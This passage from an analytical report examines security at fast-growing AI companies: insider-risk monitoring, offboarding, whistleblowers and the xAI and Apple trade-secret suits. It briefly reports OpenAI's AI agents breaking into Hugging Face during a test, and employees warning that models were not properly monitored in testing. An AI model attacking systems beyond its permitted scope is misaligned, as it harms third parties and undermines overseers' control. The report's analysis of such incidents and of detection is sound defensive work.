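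The Journal's sources described the content of OpenAI's training but did not say whether it changes employees' behaviour. The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 is not evidence that the training failed, because the training aims to help honest employees resist an approach and can do little about someone who has decided to spy.

A company could measure the effect of training by paying actors to approach employees and counting how many talk about work and how many report the conversation. Reporting is likely to be the weak point, since MITRE put the reporting rate for insider-threat incidents at no more than 39 percent. A fast-growing company has enough recruits for a fair comparison. It could train a randomly chosen half in their first week and the rest a month later, and send the actors between the two sessions.

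## Security culture and the warnings staff gave

Recruits learn the rules in training and learn which ones matter by watching their colleagues. They notice whether people lock their screens before lunch, stop a stranger who follows them through a door, or ask why someone wants access to a project. Shared habits like these make up a company's security culture.

### How habits reach new staff

Fast hiring may weaken these habits because it leaves recruits with fewer experienced colleagues to copy. Suppose a recruit joins five colleagues drawn at random from the whole company. If two-thirds of the staff are newcomers, as at Anthropic in September 2026, there is a 13 percent chance that all five are newcomers. If a tenth are new, the chance is 1 in 100,000.

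Small losses also add up. Suppose 90 percent of staff follow a rule, and recruits pick it up only 80 percent as often as existing staff do. If newcomers make up a share *s* of the staff each year, the fraction who follow the rule is multiplied each year by 1 − 0.2*s*. After three years, 85 percent of staff still follow it at a company where the newcomer share is a tenth, but only 59 percent do where the share is two-thirds. The 80 percent figure is invented. If training raised it to 100, the fraction who follow the rule would stay at 90 percent however fast the company grew.

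New managers add to the problem. A recruit who is unsure whether an outside researcher may see a document will probably ask their manager, and a manager who arrived last month can only guess. Rewards may also favour haste, because everyone notices when a team releases a model on time, but a team that spends a week reviewing permissions can rarely show that it prevented a theft.

The Border Patrol's hiring surge gives this argument little support, since the rate of allegations against staff barely changed. But border agents train at an academy and work under detailed rules, while an AI company where small groups start projects without asking permission probably depends more on habit. Such a company could test the argument by sending fake phishing emails to all its teams and comparing the results with the share of newcomers on each team.

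### Warnings at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024

Some OpenAI employees complained about security even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter described the complaints to Reuters for the November 2026 story that NDTV republished. The employees told top executives and the board that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

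Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security in 2024, said the company had "started investing in security years before ChatGPT" (*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a New York Times report republished by The Star, 2024). His statement is compatible with the complaints, because a company can invest in security and still give its staff access to too much information.

The same report revealed that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from staff discussions. Two anonymous sources said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. According to Reuters, the stolen details concerned the GPT-4 model, and OpenAI said the hacker had accessed only Slack channels open to the whole company.

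OpenAI's reply makes the breach sound less serious, but it also supports one of the staff's complaints. If employees discussed the design of a leading model in channels that everyone could read, the hacker needed only one ordinary account to read those discussions.

OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Their reasons were that the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners and that they believed the hacker was acting privately, not for a foreign state. The Star does not explain how they reached that belief, which the FBI might have been able to check. Some employees took the episode as a sign that OpenAI was not serious enough about security.

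Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on superalignment, which is research on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, according to three of Reuters's sources.

Aschenbrenner gave his own account on a podcast in June 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* quotes him as calling the company's protection against foreign theft of model weights and key methods "egregiously insufficient". He said a few colleagues and leaders read the memo first and mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. Both newspaper reports link his memo to the board with the 2023 breach.

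By his account, the board then pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, the leaders were unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi adds from the same interview that human resources called the employee's worries about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported that he and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, were fired for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information was involved. Aschenbrenner said the accusation concerned a document about safety and security measures that he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that could do anything a human brain can) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that the company had already published a similar timetable.

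He also said OpenAI told him that, without the security memo, he would have received a warning instead of losing his job. OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment. A month later its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

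He and OpenAI disagree about whether he would have kept his job without the memo. His account is detailed but comes from one party to the dispute, and OpenAI's is a short denial. According to thezvi, he refused to sign exit documents that would have let him keep shares worth close to $1 million. This suggests that he was sincere, though he may still have misjudged why OpenAI fired him.

A company has to act when staff send internal documents to outsiders, even if the staff believe they have removed the secrets. But it also needs people to report weaknesses, and fewer will do so if they think a colleague lost his job for it. Aschenbrenner said that sharing such a document was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". If he was right, OpenAI punished him for breaking a rule that its staff did not generally follow.

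In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent body, and for protection against retaliation. Two were from Google DeepMind and eleven from OpenAI, including four current OpenAI employees, who all signed anonymously. The signatories were worried about the dangers of AI in general and did not mention espionage, but employees could also have used such a channel to report weak security.

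OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected that the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they thought it right, which could be dangerous. The letter asked companies not to punish such disclosures, but only those made after other channels had failed or while no adequate anonymous channel existed.

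### The complaints that became public in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report republished by DT Next, bases this account on messages the Times had seen. The two employees said OpenAI added no further protections.

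The emails were about AI models, not spies, but they are the most direct evidence that OpenAI put a release date ahead of a security warning. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and recognised "a need to move faster". The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which gives OpenAI's defenders a reason to distrust the newspaper's choice of stories, but not to doubt that the emails exist.

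Outsiders who reported flaws also had mixed experiences. After the security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI's systems in July, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, said his group's report of a flaw exposing ChatGPT users' chat logs languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

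Pusateri said OpenAI acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported. The company fixed its side of the Hacktron flaw within about 14 hours, despite an irritated first reply. Wardle's experience is more worrying for a growing company, because he got attention through people he knew. A recruit who finds a weakness in their first month may not know anyone with the power to fix it.

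NDTV's Reuters story describes broad access through the monorepo and a lack of regular security reviews for internal tools. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices cited sandboxes, the isolated environments where researchers stress-test new models. They said employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems.

OpenAI replied that it had a strong approach to security under Stuckey, who joined in October 2024, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It did not say when the reviews began. Regular reviews matter more as a company grows. A researcher in a small group might remember which colleague changed a sandbox and why, but someone who joins later sees only the modified tool.

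Five critics are a tiny sample of the thousands who have worked at OpenAI, and people who distrust its security are more likely to talk to a reporter about it. They also spoke after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device, which may have made their old complaints seem more prescient than they had at the time. Their complaints about broad access are still credible because OpenAI has confirmed related facts, including that it has a monorepo and company-wide Slack channels.

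Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, blamed competition. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" and that moving fast mattered more to them than being secure, even against America's greatest adversaries. This was his judgement of the whole industry, not an account of a particular decision at OpenAI.

OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann responded to the staff's concerns as a whole. She said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job" and that the company would keep strengthening its defences.

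If DePue is right, competition pushes a company both to hire quickly and to postpone security work. Companies that grow fast would then tend to have weak security even if the new staff did no harm. Slower hiring alone would not fix weak security, because a company that hired nobody for a year could still skip a review to release a model before its rival.

Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security vendor Abundant Security, connected the weaknesses to growth more directly. He said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had "scaled at a blistering pace over four years" and focused more on beating its competitors. Saxe is an outsider, and "scaled" could refer to OpenAI's customers or computers as much as its staff.

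OpenAI faced another dispute over dismissals in autumn 2026 after it fired three safety researchers for "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026). In an open letter, the three denied mishandling information or leaking to the press and said abrupt dismissals were chilling the company's open culture. OpenAI said in a memo that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. The report does not specify what information was involved, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a sensible rule or discouraging criticism.

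### Thinner evidence from other companies

In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI, which advises US federal agencies, interviewed people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI companies. Its leaders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that they had found practices that would alarm security professionals. They said staff took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work, and some people ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision.

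One interviewee described a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. This reasoning was poor because a thief might use a stolen method privately, or use it to save money on a model that looks quite different. If a company teaches recruits that a lack of evidence means no theft has occurred, they will have little reason to report anything suspicious.

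The brothers refused to link any problem to a particular company, to protect their sources. The Starbucks laptops could have belonged to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or a smaller company, and there is no way to tell how common any of these habits were. Edouard Harris also claimed that thieves were stealing American AI technology "on a routine basis", but the article gives no examples.

Google DeepMind responded that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department, which had coordinated with Gladstone on the study, said the firm's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. The interviews are more than two years old, and the companies have since changed their staff and their security.

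Leaders in 2024 may have thought the stakes were lower. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told The New York Times that year that the theft of the company's latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society. She was talking about harm to the public, and Anthropic could still have lost its lead over competitors if the technology had been stolen.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, signed the open letter of June 2024 but said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at either company. This is mild evidence in their favour. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who also signed, told The New York Times in 2026 that OpenAI seemed to have very bad security, but that other AI companies were not much better.

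These accounts are too few to rank the companies. OpenAI has attracted more press attention and had more public quarrels with former staff, so its weaknesses are more likely to be reported. Fewer reported problems at Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI could mean better security, more loyal staff or less press scrutiny.

### The security campaigns of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic took engineers off other work in 2026 to improve security. Anthropic began in early April. Its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left their usual work to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

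Anthropic had an estimated 1,383 engineering staff in June, according to workforce data, so the 150 were perhaps one in nine of them. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

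One source told Reuters that OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's "production engineers" to security in August. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences* reports that OpenAI had put 25 percent of its "product engineers" on an earlier security sprint, a short campaign to find and fix weaknesses. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* describes a quarter of OpenAI's developers setting aside some time, which would be a much smaller commitment than a full reassignment.

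OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal "code red" that brought together more than 250 people from its security, product and research teams. OpenAI does not say whether this was the August campaign, and the 250 included staff who were not product engineers. If it was the same campaign and all 250 had been product engineers, OpenAI would have had about 1,000 product engineers in total, which is plausible for a company of its size.

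The teams gathered existing reports of weaknesses into a shared list and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Since engineers could close them so quickly, the issues had probably stayed open more from lack of attention than because they were difficult to solve. This would fit the staff's complaint that management put other work first, though a new tool might have found some of the issues only that morning.

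In early November, OpenAI said it was planning its "next internal security sprint", according to Mediafax. OpenAI published the announcement after Reuters had asked for comment on the staff warnings. The company may have already planned the sprint and brought the announcement forward, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

Recent incidents explain OpenAI's August campaign fairly well. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that month that the Hugging Face break-in showed the company had underestimated its models' ability to attack real systems. In *The Defender's Window*, he said OpenAI was strengthening its safety requirements as a result, which made its existing security work more urgent. Hacktron had also broken into the company in July. In its account of the "code red", OpenAI gave the related reason that new models let it examine its own systems more deeply.

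Anthropic's campaign began three months before the July incidents, so they cannot explain it. The company says its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It was using far more AI agents internally and adding infrastructure quickly, and its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic wrote this after incidents of its own, when it had an interest in showing that it had acted early, but its reasons are specific and believable.

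Anthropic's reasons do involve growth, but in computers and agents, not staff. The company had a similar problem with reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train its models. It was producing them faster than its systems could vet them, which can happen even if a company hires nobody, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them.

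The companies mostly described repairs to software and permissions. If rapid hiring had prompted the campaigns, they would probably also have announced deeper vetting, longer onboarding or training for new managers. But they might have kept staff measures private, and a company about to sell shares has little reason to volunteer that it hired too fast.

The planned share listings could have either encouraged or discouraged tighter security. A theft shortly before a listing could scare investors, so executives had a reason to fix weaknesses early. But extra security can delay AI development and possibly complicate a listing, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV. Anthropic started its campaign six months before it filed its prospectus in October, and neither company mentions a listing as a reason.

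Rapid hiring cannot be the only cause of weak security at OpenAI, because employees were complaining about it before ChatGPT, and the company had only 375 staff in February 2023. But OpenAI then doubled in size within the year, so about half of Aschenbrenner's colleagues may have been new when he wrote his memo. Growth also made the old arrangements riskier, since a Slack channel open to all staff had a few hundred potential readers in early 2023 and more than 4,000 in 2026.

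The campaigns were temporary, so people hired later missed them. Blocking outbound traffic protects Anthropic's clusters regardless of who works there, but recruits still have to learn when to question a colleague's request. If Anthropic kept growing at its recent pace, at least two-thirds of its staff in September 2027 would have joined after the campaign ended.

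## Detecting insiders among staff and leavers

Blocking outbound traffic makes it harder to send files out of a computing cluster, but employees need to open confidential files every day, so a thief's first steps may look like ordinary work. Nahum told the Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by Mint, that companies have traditionally verified a person's identity and then trusted what that person did next. This approach misses anyone who turns against the company later. An insider-risk programme tries to find such people while they still work there, and to check what departing staff take with them.

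### How an insider-risk programme works

The programme starts with logs, automatic records of what each account does. A log can show that an engineer opened a repository at two in the morning, copied 300 files to a laptop and plugged in a memory stick. To use this information, the company has to know what each employee may access and which files matter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from an industry body for frontier AI companies, therefore recommends keeping permission records up to date and labelling sensitive information. Without labels, an alarm for large transfers can't distinguish personal photographs from documents about a training method.

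Software then compares each person's activity with their own past behaviour and with their team's. The first comparison would flag an engineer who normally reads code for one product and suddenly downloads the files of four others. The second helps to explain innocent changes, such as a whole team downloading more than usual in the week before a launch.

Colleagues can report things that file records don't show, such as a hidden recorder like the one prosecutors describe at OpenAI, or a friend outside the company who keeps asking about work. The Forum recommends training staff about insider threats partly so that they hold one another to the rules.

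An investigator reviews the flags and reports, looking first for a harmless explanation such as a new project or a replacement laptop. If the investigator finds none, the company's lawyers advise on what the investigator may read and how to preserve evidence. Personnel staff help decide whether to question the employee, suspend their access or dismiss them. The timing is difficult because an early interview may prompt a thief to delete the evidence, while a long, quiet investigation gives the thief more time to copy files.

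Investigators are insiders too, and they often have more access than the people they investigate. The Forum recommends requiring two or more authorised people to cooperate on security-critical tasks. A company could apply the same rule to reading an employee's messages, so that no investigator could do it alone out of curiosity or spite.

### What growth does to the alarms

The software has no record of a newcomer's past behaviour, so it has to use the team's figures instead. Suppose an experienced engineer opens an average of 40 documents a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of 10. Software that flags anyone three standard deviations above the average would flag this engineer at 70 documents. A newcomer's team might have the same average but a standard deviation of 25, because its members do different jobs, and the newcomer would then be flagged only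 at 115. A thief who opened 40 documents for work could take almost 30 more each day as an experienced engineer, or almost 75 more as a newcomer, without being flagged.

The company could use the lower limit for everyone, but that could flag honest recruits, who read a lot in their first weeks, often about projects they will never work on. A recruit who steals from the first day could go undetected, because the software may learn to treat the theft as that person's normal behaviour.

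Role changes cause a similar problem with existing staff. OpenAI engineers have moved to another team overnight, so an engineer's sudden interest in unfamiliar code may only reflect a new assignment. An investigator can ask the engineer's manager, but the manager may also be new. Colleagues are also less likely to find a request strange if they do not yet know who normally makes it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. A company has 8,000 employees, four of them hostile insiders. Its monitor catches 90 percent of hostile insiders and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest staff. In the second column, the monitor wrongly flags 3 percent of the 3,500 newcomers because it has less information about them. The figures of 8,000 and 3,500 come from OpenAI's reported hiring plan, and the other numbers are invented.

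| | Same error rate for everyone | Higher error rate for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| False flags, 4,500 longer-serving staff | 45 | 45 |
| False flags, 3,500 newcomers | 35 | 105 |
| All false flags | 80 | 150 |
| True flags | about 4 | about 4 |
| Share of flags that are real | 4.3% | 2.3% |

Even a good monitor flags mostly honest people, because they far outnumber hostile insiders. With *N* employees, *k* hostile insiders, a detection rate *d* and a false-flag rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is *dk* / (*dk* + *f*(*N* − *k*)). If the number of insiders rises in proportion to the staff, a larger company has more flags to review, but the same share are correct. Growth lowers that share only if newcomers are harder to judge, which is the assumption in the second column, and the effect should fade once they have built up a record.

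Nobody outside these companies knows how many hostile insiders they have. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses security for companies, told the Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He offered no evidence. Even with six insiders instead of four, only about 3.5 percent of the flags in the second column would point to actual insiders.

The workload depends on how often the monitor makes these errors. If the percentages apply to a whole year, one investigator could handle the 150 false flags. If they apply to each week, there would be about 7,800 a year, enough to occupy more than four people full-time at an hour per flag. Investigators who clear dozens of honest colleagues every week may also start clearing everyone quickly.

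A company can reduce false flags by waiting for a second sign, such as a transfer to a personal account after a large download. If 90 percent of the hostile insiders and 5 percent of the wrongly flagged staff showed the second sign, the roughly 150 flags would fall to about 3 true ones and 7 or 8 false ones. Nearly a third would be real. But the second sign may come only after the files have left the company.

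### Who investigates the staff

OpenAI was recruiting insider-risk investigators by January 2024, when its staff was probably not much larger than the 770 it had in late 2023. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* describes an advertisement for an investigator who would design indicators of insider risk, carry out discreet inquiries with the legal and personnel departments, train staff and help block the transfer of sensitive data. Candidates needed at least three years of cybersecurity experience and had to know the software that gathers logs and analyses users' behaviour. OpenAI had therefore planned for this work before most of its present staff arrived, though the advertisement does not show how many investigators it hired.

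In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. According to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times report, OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, and Constantin does not say how many people hold these jobs. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal that the security team has experience in insider risk as well as physical and information security.

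Former intelligence officers know how a foreign service recruits people and how to run a quiet inquiry, but they may know less about how an AI researcher works. A download that would alarm them could be a normal first step in an experiment, so investigators need help from engineers who understand the systems.

Neither company appears to have published the size of its insider-risk team. Without those figures, the best available test of whether these teams have kept pace with hiring is an indirect comparison between the counter-intelligence hires that Ma reported for Anthropic and the growth in the company's total staff.

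| Year | Counter-intelligence hires | Growth in total staff | Hires per 100 added staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9 | about 650 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 14 | about 1,360 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 33, to mid-November | about 3,000, to September | 1.1 |

On these figures, Anthropic's security hiring fell slightly behind its growth in 2025 and has roughly matched it since. The evidence is weak, because the 2026 figures cover different periods and many of these hires may not monitor staff. Most of them are also new, since 33 of the 56 hired over the three years joined in 2026. OpenAI's headcount in 2026 is too uncertain for the same comparison.

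### When someone resigns

A resignation gives investigators a good reason to look closely at one person. Suppose 450 employees leave in a year, including two of the four hostile insiders. A monitor with the original error rates would flag four or five honest leavers and probably both hostile ones, so more than a quarter of the people flagged would be hostile. This favours spending time on leavers, who often take files to a new job, but checking leavers does not catch an insider who stays.

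The review has to cover the weeks before the resignation, because a careful thief copies files before giving notice. The company also has to choose when to end the leaver's access. Many employees work for a few weeks after giving notice and still need some of their files, so the company can remove access to sensitive projects first and the rest on the last day. Bloomberg reported that Apple sent the head of its smart-glasses work home immediately when he left for OpenAI in June 2026. Two years earlier, it had let another executive, Tang Tan, stay for months to hand over his work.

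On a leaver's last day, the company disables their main login, ends open sessions on phones and laptops, and collects their badge and equipment. It must also close any accounts with outside suppliers that do not use the main login, and replace any shared passwords the leaver knew. The leaver usually confirms in writing that they have returned everything. A short interview can remind an honest person that methods they remember may also be confidential.

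Fast growth makes offboarding harder because the company issues accounts and devices more quickly and may lose track of who has them. Its hiring also creates offboarding work at other companies. For example, more than 400 people have left Apple for OpenAI.

### xAI's cases against an engineer and OpenAI

Xuechen Li was one of xAI's first 20 employees and had broad access to its technology. According to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*, xAI alleges that he copied confidential information about its chatbot, Grok, to personal devices on 25 July 2025, a few days before resigning to join OpenAI. xAI sued on 28 August, and its *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of trade-secret theft, fraud and breaking both his confidentiality agreement and a certificate related to his departure. heise online's *No plausible claim* reports a further allegation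 that he admitted taking xAI's entire source code.

Li's lawyer conceded that a temporary restraining order was coming, and a judge issued it on 2 September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that the lawyer objected to parts of the order because they could force Li to incriminate himself when he might also face a criminal case. The objection is not an admission, and no final judgment in the suit appears to have been reported.

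If the allegations against Li are true, his case is a poor example of the danger from new hires. He was one of xAI's longest-serving employees, and he had probably gained his access when the company was too small to divide up its work.

xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had poached employees and encouraged them to steal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and only to eight employees who had left for it at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She added that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of the former employees themselves.

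By June, xAI's amended case had narrowed to the allegation that Li disclosed training techniques for the Grok 4 model in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend it. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains her two reasons. First, xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew it was hearing a trade secret, because the word "confidential" on a slide could have had an innocent meaning. Second, under federal trade-secret law, a company does not wrongly acquire a secret just by listening when a candidate volunteers it.

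xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal. Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, reports that OpenAI asked the same day for more than $1 million in legal costs, arguing that xAI had sued first and looked for evidence later. The judge refused on 30 September. She found that the allegations fell short but were not "objectively specious", as Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, summarises the ruling.

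The dismissal means that xAI failed to allege enough wrongdoing by OpenAI, and it leaves open whether Li shared xAI's secrets. Unless the appeal changes this, a company will find it hard to win a case against a former employee's new employer without evidence that the new employer asked for the secrets or used them. Logs from before the departure can help prove what the employee took, but they are unlikely to show what happened to it afterwards.

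### Apple's case and OpenAI's reply

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, along with Tan, who is now OpenAI's hardware chief, and Chang Liu, an engineer who had left Apple for OpenAI in January. The lawsuit is about consumer devices, not AI models, but it contains the most detailed public allegations of failed offboarding at either company.

Apple says Liu kept a company laptop and found a software bug that still let him into its file servers (Gurman, 2026, *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple*). "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he allegedly wrote to a colleague still at Apple. Apple claims in its suit that he then downloaded hardware designs and testing procedures while working for OpenAI, and that the colleague helped him get more before joining OpenAI too.

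If this is accurate, Apple neither recovered a device nor ended the leaver's access. The colleague's alleged help also shows a limit of offboarding, because closing a leaver's account does not stop a friend from using another account.

Apple also alleges that Tan used OpenAI's recruiting interviews to gather information about unreleased products and asked candidates to bring in components. It says OpenAI gave recruits a checklist that helped them avoid Apple's security staff when they left. Apple says it raised its concerns with OpenAI in February and got no answer.

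OpenAI denies the allegations and says it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". In August it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Liu had been trying to help a former colleague and that Tan had followed normal recruiting standards (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2026).

Later that month Apple accused OpenAI of destroying evidence. Apple claimed that Liu told a colleague to destroy some of it, and that other people at OpenAI knew he could still reach Apple's files at outside cloud-storage providers, according to The Straits Times' *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case* (2026). Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that in October the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly. The judge also called Apple's concerns about preserving some of the evidence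 "well-taken", which is not a finding that anyone destroyed evidence.

On 14 October, OpenAI told the court that a former employee had sent more than a hundred of its confidential files to personal accounts. It said the man had come from Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) reports that the files allegedly included images of an unreleased device, manufacturing data and supplier information. OpenAI says he sent some of them just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, his last day.

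OpenAI said it learned of this through a recent forensic investigation for the lawsuit. It first contacted Apple about the files on 9 October, about four months after he left. If its account is right, either its monitoring missed the transfers or nobody recognised what they meant. File transfers to a personal account on someone's last day are among the easier things to look for.

Apple replied that it had searched for OpenAI's information and found none, and that OpenAI had gone to court without answering Apple's request for more detail. Republic World's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* reports that OpenAI suggested in November that the man may have joined to steal the documents. If so, he was an infiltrator whom OpenAI's hiring checks missed. But OpenAI is inferring his motive from the timing, and it made the suggestion in counterclaims against Apple, which was suing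 it.

This allegation comes closest to linking rapid hiring with an insider case at OpenAI. The man was a newcomer throughout his time there, and OpenAI was building its hardware team quickly. But nothing in the filings reported so far shows that a company hiring more slowly would have checked him better or noticed the files sooner.

The counterclaims, filed on 27 November, also criticise how Apple treats departing staff. OpenAI says Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, makes it hard to separate work from personal material when they leave, and continues to access those accounts afterwards. OpenAI and the two employees had already argued that Apple's suit relied on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages. Separate work devices would avoid much of this trouble, because the company could take back its laptop without keeping the employee's personal data.

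OpenAI also objects to Apple's one-year ban on recruiting former colleagues. Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* that OpenAI considers Apple's definition of confidential information broad enough to cover almost anything employees learn at work. Apple called the counterclaims a transparent attempt to distract from its case.

On 30 November Apple asked to update its lawsuit, saying it had identified at least 481 stolen trade secrets and expected to find more. The Business Times' *Apple alleges 481 secrets stolen by OpenAI are ‘tip’ of iceberg* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues. OpenAI agreed after the judge said he was likely to order it. In October he told the lawyers to plan for a trial in July 2027. The court has not decided whether either company stole anything.

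### Whistleblowers and open research

Monitoring that catches thieves can also identify whistleblowers. If an employee opens a report on a model's dangers and a newspaper quotes it two days later, investigators can get a short list of suspects from the access log. An employee who knows this may decide not to raise the problem. Aschenbrenner's dismissal gave OpenAI's staff reason to wonder how the company distinguishes spies from critics.

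A manager who wanted to silence an employee could search months of logs for a minor breach of the rules and use it as the official reason for dismissal. Devin Kim's suit against xAI shows why employees may fear this, although it does not allege that monitoring played a part. Kim, an engineer who now heads a think tank on AI safety, says xAI fired him for repeatedly warning about Grok, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* adds his claim that a co-founder dismissed him in September 2025 before he could present his findings to the team. Neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, had commented when that report appeared.

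Monitoring can also discourage open research. Good ideas often come from reading about other people's projects, which a monitor is likely to treat as unusual. If it flagged 1 percent of honest staff each week, independently of earlier weeks, an honest employee would have a 41 percent chance of being flagged at least once in a year. At the newcomers' rate of 3 percent, the chance would be 79 percent. Staff who learned of this would probably read less widely, even if investigators quietly cleared nearly everyone flagged.

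Supporters of monitoring can reply that a company can keep reporting channels separate from insider-risk work. An outside organisation could receive the reports and pass them to the board without names. The company could also bar investigators from trying to identify who made a report, and require a lawyer outside the security team to approve any inquiry into someone known to have raised a concern.

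The law already protects some reports. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees whose work involves the most serious safety risks, but it does not cover every engineer who notices that too many people have access to a repository.

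A separate reporting channel works only if employees can use it without leaving traces. Someone who reaches it from a company laptop may appear in the network logs, so employees need to be able to use a personal phone. In a small team, the content of a report may identify its author. Executives can also ignore an anonymous report more easily than a colleague who keeps asking questions in meetings.

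Documents are the hardest part, because a whistleblower may need to copy confidential files to prove a claim, and a thief who is caught can say he was gathering evidence. The number of files and their destination help to distinguish the two. Three safety reports sent to a regulator suggest a whistleblower, and a hundred manufacturing files in a personal account suggest a thief, but an engineer who saves a few training records at home before deciding whom to tell could be either. If a company let staff lodge documents with the outside organisation, honest employees would have a safe place to put them, and investigators would have a better reason to question anyone who sent files elsewhere.

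## The Google and OpenAI insider prosecutions

Two criminal cases in San Francisco give the fullest public accounts of how an engineer was hired at a leading AI company, gained access and came under suspicion. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's trade secrets. In October prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan over a recorder hidden at OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remain unproven.

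### Linwei Ding at Google

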